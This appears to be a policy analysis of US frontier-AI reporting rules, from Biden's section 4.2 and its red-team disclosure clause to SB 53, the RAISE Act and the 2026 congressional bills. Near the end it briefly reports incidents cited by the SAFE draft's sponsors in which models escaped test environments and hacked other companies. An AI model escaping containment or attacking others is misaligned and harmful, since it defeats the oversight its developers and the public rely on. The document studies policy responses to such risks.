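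Start-ups had some reason to distrust a reporting threshold that officials could change. BIS could have reassured them by exempting companies whose revenue or annual AI spending fell below a certain level, but its draft rule included no such exemption.

### Developers who release their weights

Some developers publish their model weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Opponents argued that these developers could not answer questions written for companies that keep their weights secret. The Center for Data Innovation said that contributors to an open project may work informally and in several countries, so it may be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" the model, and nobody may be in a position to report on its security. The centre wanted BIS to keep the reports but adjust them for open models. Chilson also told the House subcommittee that it was unclear how the order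 applied to open-source software. He cited an open letter that Andreessen Horowitz had sent to Biden. Its signatories included the heads of Shopify, Replit and the French AI developer Mistral.

A company that trains a large model and then releases its weights can easily answer the questions. Before the release, it can describe how it protects the weights, and afterwards it can answer that anyone may have a copy. People who only download the model would have had nothing to file, because BIS's draft applied to those who conducted a training run above the threshold or acquired a large enough cluster.

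A volunteer project with no legal owner would have been a problem, since it is hard to say who should file the report. But such a project would have needed about $139 million worth of computing to be covered by the rules, and the Center for Data Innovation names no such project.

Small companies that modify open models worried that BIS would count the original developer's training together with their own fine-tuning. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a released model trained with 10^26 operations might then have had to report. The draft refers to "conducting" a run above the threshold, which suggests that only the start-up's own training would count. CCIA asked BIS to list the activities that did not count as training, which would have settled the question.

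### The race with China

Nancy Mace told the hearing that the greatest security risk in AI was losing the American lead to China, and that a duty to share critical data could scare off new developers or send them abroad, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript. Senator Ted Cruz applied the argument to AI regulation more generally in a July 2024 speech published by the Senate Commerce Committee, warning that overly broad rules would drive innovation "across the Pacific to China".

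Both sides argued from comparisons with Europe or from analogy. Thierer noted that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies were American, while it was hard to name a European one. Cruz credited light regulation of the internet with helping the American economy to outgrow Europe's by nearly half. These figures may partly reflect decades of policy on privacy, competition, tax and investment, but they are very weak evidence of what a quarterly questionnaire would cost 15 companies. Gerald Connolly replied by quoting an earlier witness, Rumman Chowdhury, who had said that "brakes help you drive faster", but this analogy was no better evidence.

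Little in the design of the duties could have slowed developers down. A developer did not have to wait for BIS before it trained or released a model. An American company could not have avoided reporting by training abroad, because the draft covered the foreign branches of organisations formed under US law. It would have had to move the company itself, a disproportionate step to avoid a $67,000 task. Reporting might still have taken time from a few engineers whose work was hard to replace, but no critic estimated how much. Nobody showed that a developer had delayed or moved a training run because of the January survey.

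### Could reporting have led to more expensive rules?

Opponents had a better argument about the regulation and liability that might follow. The law firm Dorsey (2024) told clients that the proposed rule restricted nothing by itself but would gather information that could lead to further regulation. Chilson warned that voluntary guidance under other parts of the order would lay the groundwork for enforcement, because the Federal Trade Commission often uses such guidance to decide whether a company has acted unfairly. Courts could also adopt NIST's testing standards when deciding whether a developer had been negligent. A company that had reported weak test results might find it harder to defend itself, although section 705 would have kept the reports themselves confidential.

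Supporters of reporting openly hoped it would lead to further action. Bullock called the rule "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models", because officials would learn what to ask and how to interpret the answers. MIRI hoped the information would help the government "prevent or halt dangerous AI development".

The questionnaire could also have grown, since the draft let BIS add topics. MIRI suggested dozens of questions, including ones about companies' electricity contracts, customers who rented computing below the threshold, internal forecasts of what future models could do, emergency shutdown drills and details of employees who had recently left. The Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* also asked for broader quarterly reports. If BIS had accepted even half of MIRI's list, the estimate of 333 hours would have been far too low. SIIA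 worried that so much material would overwhelm the bureau as well as the companies, and recommended keeping only the questions that mattered for national security.

Any estimate of these later costs depends on how likely the later rules seem. A licensing system would almost certainly have needed a new law, so Congress could have weighed its costs separately. Officials may also decide to leave an industry alone once they have more information about it. Open-source developers had feared that the order was the first step towards restricting open models, because Biden had told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, to study their risks. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the models and keep the option of restricting future ones.

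## Should developers have to give the government their red-team results?

A developer's red-team results were probably the most useful information that section 4.2 required for officials, and the most awkward for the developer to hand over. The results describe the harmful things testers got a model to do, and sometimes how the testers did it. A company could accept that the reporting took little work and still not want this material on a government server.

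### What the clause covered

Until NIST had written guidance on red-team testing, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run in four areas: biological weapons, software flaws, influence over events, and self-replication. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave examples of such results in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). For biological weapons, a developer might compare how well people plan an attack with and without a model's help. For software flaws, it might report how many of 40 professional-level hacking challenges the model solved. METR suggested no test specifically for the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events", a phrase vague enough to cover both political persuasion and operating machinery.

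Developers also had to describe what they had done in response to the results, such as adding safeguards, but they did not have to run any tests.

The reporting duty was meant to change once NIST's guidance existed. The order then called for results from "relevant AI red-team testing based on" that guidance, but did not say whether developers still had to report tests they had designed differently. If they did not, a company could have withheld a worrying result because its testers had used their own method. By October 2024 NIST had published only a draft of the guidance. BIS's proposed rule did not settle the question either. Its text mentioned neither the guidance nor the four areas, although BIS listed the areas in its explanation in the Federal Register.

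METR asked BIS to put both back. It also noticed a mistake in the wording, which listed mitigations that "improve performance on these red-team tests" as an example of a safety measure. If a test measures how much a model helps with a biological weapon, better performance means the model is more dangerous.

### Why officials wanted the results

Defenders of the clause argued that officials cannot prepare for a danger they do not know about. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, told BIS that the government needed the information to prepare for threats to national security and public safety. A developer's staff will often be the first to see a new ability. If their tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through a difficult step in making a pathogen, officials could tighten the screening of synthetic DNA purchases, which Biden was setting up under another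 part of the executive order. If the model could break into a common type of software, officials could warn the people who run it. A lawsuit filed after a disaster would come too late for officials to take either precaution.

BIS's timetable suited this purpose badly. A developer might have returned its answers for the April round in mid-May, then found something alarming in testing on 20 May. Its next notice would have been due on 15 July. Even if BIS had sent its questions that day, the developer would have had until 14 August to answer them, almost three months after the discovery, and could have released the model in the meantime. Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) recommended that companies report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week. Without a change like this, the reports would have helped officials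 follow trends but not respond to unexpected discoveries.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

Requiring companies to disclose their red-team results adds little if they would disclose the same results anyway, and many do publish some. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in a "model card" or "system card", a document that accompanies a new model.

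AI companies vary widely in how well they share information and assess risk. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside reviewers graded nine companies. On information sharing, three received a B- or better and six received a D+ or worse. On risk assessment, no company scored above a C+ and four failed. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the reviewers relied largely on public documents, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little could get a worse grade than its testing deserves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey. Only xAI is American, so the BIS rule would have had little effect on the other three.

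*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The index covers much more than safety tests, so the fall does not prove that companies now publish fewer red-team results. The middle-ranking scores of the largest American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are more telling. The paper interprets them as a sign that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but see little to gain from the top.

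Companies also choose which results to publish. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard report in which developers would say whether they tested earlier versions of a model and left out the results. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) draws a parallel with nutrition labels, which makers of healthy food tend to volunteer and makers of unhealthy food often omit until the law requires them. The parallel is imperfect because food labels work by informing shoppers, whereas BIS would have kept the reports secret, so any benefit would have had to come from what officials did with them.

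In SB 53, its 2025 law on the most powerful models, California's legislature similarly found that not all developers were voluntarily providing "consistent and sufficient" reporting (reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026).

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes voluntary outside reviews that have the same weakness, because the developer can keep adverse findings from the public. It also gives a better example, METR's Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for the report and let it publish without their approval.

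A model card is a poor substitute for a confidential report to the government. Even a company that wants to be open has good reason to leave the details of a bioweapons red-team test out of a public document, and it can tell the government more than it can safely publish.

### Theft

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive", yet it planned to receive the quarterly notices by email. SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694-AJ55* (2024) objected in particular to sending an encrypted attachment in one email and its password in another, because an intruder who got into the inbox would have both. The association wanted BIS to keep the data in an isolated system with strict limits on access and copying. Among the rule's supporters, METR asked for end-to-end encryption and defences against phishing, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. BIS had left the method for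 submitting detailed answers to later instructions, so it could have adopted these suggestions without rewriting the rule.

For years, high-risk chemical plants had to send federal officials their security plans and vulnerability assessments. In January 2024 an intruder broke into a device connected to the system that held these files, and returned several times over two days. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the system, took it offline on 26 January. CISA (2024) told the plants that it had found no evidence of stolen data, and that it had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. The episode shows that the critics' fear of a break-in was realistic, but also that a carefully built database can protect its files when one happens.

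The more detail the reports contain, the more a thief could gain from them. A score on a hacking test is of little use to a criminal, but a transcript of the prompts that got a model to write a working attack might help one. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses the same risk when companies share transcripts with outside testers, and suggests redacting sensitive parts and restricting who can read the most dangerous reports.

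The Future of Life Institute nevertheless asked BIS to collect all the raw data, including what testers typed and what the model answered. It had a good reason: averages hide the worst cases. In its example, a model makes 100 biologists 10% better on average at developing a weapon, but ten of them become 20% better. As a fallback, the institute proposed that companies report the range and distribution of results. BIS would have done better to start with that proposal, since those figures show the worst case without giving a thief the prompts. Officials who needed the transcripts could have read them at the company under their section 705 inspection power.

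### Trade secrets

Americans for Prosperity Foundation also objected that the rule endangered companies' proprietary information. But under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, an official who wilfully discloses information a company has asked to keep confidential faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

CCIA acknowledged this protection in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* but asked BIS to state outright that nobody could obtain the reports through a Freedom of Information Act request. SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised the same point. The request was reasonable, and BIS would have lost nothing by granting it.

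The protection has some gaps. The president can lift it in the interest of national defence without the company's consent. Section 705(d) does not specify whether BIS may pass a report to another agency, and METR wanted BIS to publish guidelines on such sharing. In its *Response to BIS reporting requirements* (2024), MIRI wanted BIS to share results on dangerous abilities with the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, according to Bullock, wanted BIS to use the information only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

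Developers also have more reason to guard other secrets than their red-team results. MIRI proposed three levels of confidentiality. It put test results in the middle level and new training methods in the highest, along with the location of model weights and cybersecurity details. A rival would learn far more from a description of a better training method than from hearing that a model did well on a biology test. The trade-secret objection therefore applies more to MIRI's proposed questions about training techniques than to the red-team clause.

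### Would companies test less?

Under the order, developers could avoid reporting bad results by not looking for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies suppress the findings of security breach investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. But those companies are afraid of being sued, and reports to BIS would have been confidential. The paper recommends disclosure mandates as part of the remedy.

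*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also accepts that demanding more disclosure may make developers less willing to take part in outside reviews, but this concerns voluntary reviews with public reports, which a company can decline. The Center for Data Innovation worried that open-source developers might contribute less and share fewer improvements if they had to report centrally, though it gave no example.

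No study seems to have measured whether mandatory disclosure has led AI developers to test less. The signs from 2026 are mildly reassuring. California and New York have passed laws requiring confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from companies' internal use of AI, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The same year, four leading developers let METR examine their most capable internal models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five companies had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some of these lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. A developer could still skip a test that might embarrass it, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

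BIS could have removed much of the temptation to skip tests by asking each developer to list the areas it had not tested. A developer that skipped the biology tests would then have had to admit it. The Center for AI Policy wanted the law to go further and require safety measures or clarify who is liable for harm, because reporting alone does not make a company act responsibly.

A company might also run the tests and understate the results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* says this is possible where no outsider can check, but that the incentive is weak because a false report leaves a written record that may surface later. The Future of Life Institute proposed a more direct safeguard, a confidential channel for employees to tell BIS if the company's report omitted their findings.

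### Can anyone compare the results?

SIIA pointed to "the early state of the science" of testing for dangerous abilities. It called the popular benchmarks imperfect proxies that developers might game, and asked BIS to allow open-ended answers. OpenAI, by contrast, had asked BIS to collect only standardised information. SIIA also noted that developers apply many safeguards in the finished product, so results for the model without them can mislead.

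SIIA was right about the science, since two companies can both report that their model gave "limited help" with a biological weapon even if one hired virologists for a month and the other gave students an afternoon. This would be a serious problem if BIS could pass or fail models on their scores, but it had no such power. Officials would only read the reports, and for that they needed to know how each company did the test. The Future of Life Institute wanted reports to include the method, its limitations, any results the company had left out, and anonymous profiles of the testers with their expertise and financial ties. With that information, an official could see that the two findings were not equivalent. BIS did not explicitly request any of it in its draft, although it could have done so in its questionnaire.

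### Free speech and licensing

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. A week before BIS published its draft, a federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. The court objected that the reports forced companies to take positions on contested subjects. Most of the red-team clause looks constitutional because it asked for facts, such as the number of hacking challenges a model solved, and BIS would not have published them. BIS would have had a weaker case if it had asked companies for opinions, such as the internal forecasts MIRI wanted or METR's suggested survey of how much faster employees expected AI to improve.

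Some opponents also saw the reports as a first step towards licensing, and the order gave them some grounds. In section 4.4, Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the training, release and use of models that might help with weapons of mass destruction, including possible requirements for safety tests. In its comment, SIIA asked BIS to focus less on "the concept of a 'pause'" in development and not to assume that outside evaluators could judge whether a model was fit to release. If BIS's first survey had asked about these subjects, some of its questions resembled those a licensing authority would ask.

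But BIS would almost certainly have needed a new law to turn the reports into a licensing system. OpenAI's proposed limit on how BIS used the information would not have ruled out licensing, because an official could have argued that licensing also served to keep AI safe and reliable. A firm guarantee that reporting would never lead to licensing would have had to come from Congress, and a later Congress could still have repealed it.

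## Where did compute thresholds and reporting duties reappear?

In September 2024, while BIS was still taking comments on its proposed rule, California Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, which would have put the order's threshold into state law. The bill, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing also cost over $100 million. It required far more of developers than Biden's order did. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. It would later have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of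 damage.

If a violation caused death, injury or damage, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. The maximum fine for ignoring a survey under the Defense Production Act (DPA) was $10,000.

Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders had attacked Biden's order, campaigned against SB 1047 on behalf of start-ups and open-source developers. The complaint about start-ups was weak, since the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered one. The firm's objection about open models was stronger, because a developer that released its weights could have remained responsible for a modified copy unless someone else had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning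 it. OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate the most powerful models.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when a small specialised one might be just as dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation soon raised a similar objection to the BIS rule. The objection was stronger against SB 1047, because its threshold triggered audits and a possible ban on release, while the BIS rule only required companies to answer a questionnaire.

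### A licence to export model weights

BIS used the threshold of 10^26 operations again on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order, in an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also required a licence to send a model's weights to most foreign countries if the model's training exceeded the threshold and its developer kept the weights private. BIS exempted any private model less powerful than the best model with public weights, so the control would have loosened as open models improved.

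The export rule was stricter than a reporting duty, because a company needed permission before it acted. It also had a different legal basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison. Revoking Biden's order therefore did not revoke the export rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Nvidia had called the rule misguided, and Senator Ted Cruz said he had opposed it for months. They were mainly worried about American companies losing sales abroad, which was never an issue with section 4.2.

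### The laws in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill that followed much of it. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, a point BIS had left unclear. Any developer of such a model must publish a report about it on release. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. They must publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights and respond to incidents. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary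 of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that injures someone. The deadline is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act has the same compute and revenue tests but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

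In SB 53's first year, the public has seen only what companies have published about themselves, including the fuller safety frameworks that the Future of Life Institute noticed as the deadlines approached. The reports on incidents and internal use are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised summaries of the incidents until January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats California as still at the beginning of implementation. The state has yet to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports. The study says it also needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These are large gaps in a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence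 for later policy, though the study calls it a critical first step.

### The bills in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had tried in 2024 to cut off all funding for section 4.2, became the lead Republican writing a federal version. On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

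Its chapter on frontier models resembles SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a framework. Developers would report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at risk. They could be fined up to $1 million a day. Obernolte and Trahan also added private auditors, which they call independent verification organisations. CAISI would license these auditors, and each large developer would have to hire one to check whether it followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. In an FAQ, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private auditors would be more agile than a federal regulator.

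In return, for three years the draft would have overridden all state laws aimed specifically at AI model development, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, called this a "generational mistake" in a statement on the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, who had welcomed the BIS rule in 2024, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but thinks that overriding so many state laws would make it do more harm than good.

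On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the frontier chapter as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers by size. All of them would have to publish a report when they released a model, including the results of their tests for catastrophic risk. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A developer that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years would also need a public framework, a yearly audit, and a quarterly summary for the department of the risks from its internal use of models. For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, a licensed auditor would assess whether their precautions were adequate and report at least every six months.

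The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a developer from training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, with fresh findings needed to renew a final order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

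Events over the summer led some members of Congress to seek stricter rules. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called in August for a September committee vote and for the act to include language on containing models. His call followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to set binding safety standards and let states go further.

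By December the leading proposals in the House had moved towards those groups' position. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

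Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would create a licensing system by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

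The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities, or limit the "inputs" to developing them. The most obvious input is computing power, which Biden had used only to decide who should file reports. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim thinks is far too long at the current pace of AI.

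None of the federal texts is law. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Main reports | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4.2 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Training plans, security, red-team results, clusters | Commerce Department, in confidence | $10,000 fine or a year in prison |
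| SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million, or fine-tuning such a model for over $10 million | Safety plan, audits, incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general; redacted versions for the public | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, model reports, incidents within 15 days, quarterly risk summaries | Public and Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
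| RAISE Act | Signed; in force from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incidents within 72 hours | Public and state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Frontier models; more duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, model reports, incidents within 15 days, audits | Public and CAISI | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026; since revised | 10^26 operations; further duties by revenue and AI spending | Framework, model reports, incidents within 72 hours, quarterly risk summaries, audits | Public and Commerce Department | $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

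### What the later texts changed

Biden's compute threshold has outlasted his order. Obernolte and Trahan's July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would keep it and let the Commerce Department raise it but not lower it. That should reassure start-ups that feared officials would gradually extend the rules to them. But the bill also tells the department to set the threshold so that it covers the models that pose catastrophic risks, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Such algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, which the department could not do.

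Advance notice of large training runs has largely disappeared. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER Act do not require it, nor do they require reports on computing clusters. Under FRONTIER, a large developer would have to register before it could develop a frontier model, but it would list only its names, offices, main owners and contacts. Officials would learn more than BIS had asked for about how companies manage risk and what had gone wrong, but they might hear of a new model only when its developer released it or reported an incident.

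Legislators did not need the DPA. California and New York used their ordinary lawmaking power, and FRONTIER rests on Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce. A federal statute would not be open to Chilson's main objection, that Biden had put new duties on private companies without a vote in Congress, or to Mehra's argument that section 705 did not cover these reports.

Legislators also made much of the information public. BIS would have kept everything confidential, but under SB 53 and FRONTIER anyone can read a large developer's framework and a version of its risk assessments, after the company has removed trade secrets and dangerous details. Publishing these documents reduces what a hacker could gain by breaking into government computers. But public reports are easier to challenge under the First Amendment, and *X Corp. v. Bonta* would help a challenger because a framework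 contains a company's judgements about which risks are acceptable. The most sensitive material would remain confidential. FRONTIER would exempt auditors' reports held by the Commerce Department from the Freedom of Information Act. Three trade groups had asked BIS to spell out this kind of protection in 2024.

The company-size tests address much of the complaint about small businesses but leave a gap, because a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to move out of FRONTIER's lowest tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI research but sold nothing would need no framework or audit, even if it had the world's most capable model. If it never released the model, it would have to report only critical safety incidents. A test based on spending alone would cover such a laboratory.

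FRONTIER also repeats an old ambiguity about small companies that adapt someone else's model. It counts the original training together with "any subsequent fine-tuning", so a start-up that made minor changes to an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations might have to publish a report about its version. The bill's definition of a frontier developer suggests that the start-up's own training would have to exceed that threshold, but the definition could be clearer.

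The biggest addition in the 2026 bills is the power to block a model. Carl Szabo's warning about bureaucrats shutting down AI investments was wrong about Biden's order but fits these bills better, although under FRONTIER the government would have to prove its case at a hearing. Opponents had also predicted that reporting would lead to licensing. The MONITOR Act would require licences, but the government never built the reporting system that was supposed to lead to them. The SAFE draft's sponsors instead cited recent incidents, including models that had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies.

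### One rulebook or fewer rules?

A former critic of the order can support a federal AI law without having changed his mind about reporting. Thierer told Congress in 2024 that it should write a national framework and override state laws, so someone who agreed with him could back a federal bill two years later to get the override. Stronger evidence of a change of mind would be that the critic now accepts duties that apply before any harm has occurred, and would still accept them if the states kept their own laws.

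Obernolte accepts such duties, since the bill he introduced in July is much more demanding than the section he tried to defund. He may always have accepted them, because his 2024 amendment would have blocked only Biden's version and did not address what Congress should do. He said in July that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would also have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models, and its summary named the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

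In May 2025, Thierer testified for a pause on state AI laws. Cruz led the effort to get one through the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from a budget bill. The pause would have blocked state rules without putting federal duties on developers in their place, consistent with the preference for fewer rules in both men's arguments against section 4.2.

When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, praised some of its provisions for start-ups but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. The firm also helped fund Leading the Future, a political group whose first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, when he ran for Congress. The size tests seem to have softened the firm's complaint about start-ups, but not its opposition to state rules on AI development.

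OpenAI had not opposed mandatory reporting in 2024, but it had fought SB 1047 on the ground that such rules should be federal. On 2 June 2026 it proposed what it called "reverse federalism", which would copy the laws of California and New York and a similar Illinois bill into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI accepted the duties along with the override, as a company that really wanted a single set of rules would.

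The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that supporters of a single national standard argue it would spare companies from following different rules in every state. The argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because New York has copied so much of California's law. A company that can report an incident within New York's 72 hours can also meet California's 15-day deadline. The bigger risk for developers is that the states' rules will diverge later. Some industry groups opposed the June draft even though it promised to override state rules, and civil society and labour groups opposed it too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

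Republicans also disagree about how much to leave to the states. Utah's attorney general led the 2024 letter against Biden's order, but Maloy, a Utah congresswoman, said when she presented the SAFE outline that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The revised FRONTIER Act would also keep stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking, so it is too early to tell whether he would support the duties without an override of state laws.

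## How did government testing of new models return under the Trump administration?

Trump ended the duty to report test results in January 2025, but he kept the office that ran its own tests. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, early access to their most powerful models. These agreements were voluntary and separate from section 4.2, and the institute tested the models itself instead of collecting the companies' results. That November, it published its findings on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic was already selling, as Mike Masnick of Techdirt notes.

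In 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and moved its focus from safety research to standards and national security, but testing continued. By 2026 five companies, including Google, Microsoft and xAI, had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and the center had completed more than 40 evaluations with fewer than 200 staff, according to The Next Web. The arrangement has no basis in statute, and CAISI cannot block a release.

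### Claude Mythos and the abandoned draft

In April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in the major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched. Early access to such a model matters because a bank's engineers can repair their systems if they get it a month before criminals do, but not if everyone gets it on the same day. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and the White House soon wanted a say in who received it.

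In May, officials discussed some ideas that were much stricter than section 4.2, including a formal government review of new models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, might have overseen it. Politico reported that companies might need a "green light" before releasing their most advanced models, according to the Miami Herald, and Tom's Hardware mentions an early draft that would have made the review mandatory. The companies cooperated because they wanted to get defensive tools to the people who protect computer systems and to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

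Trump's advisers split into three camps, according to a Politico account summarised in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, favoured innovation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because foreign adversaries might use them as weapons. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models.

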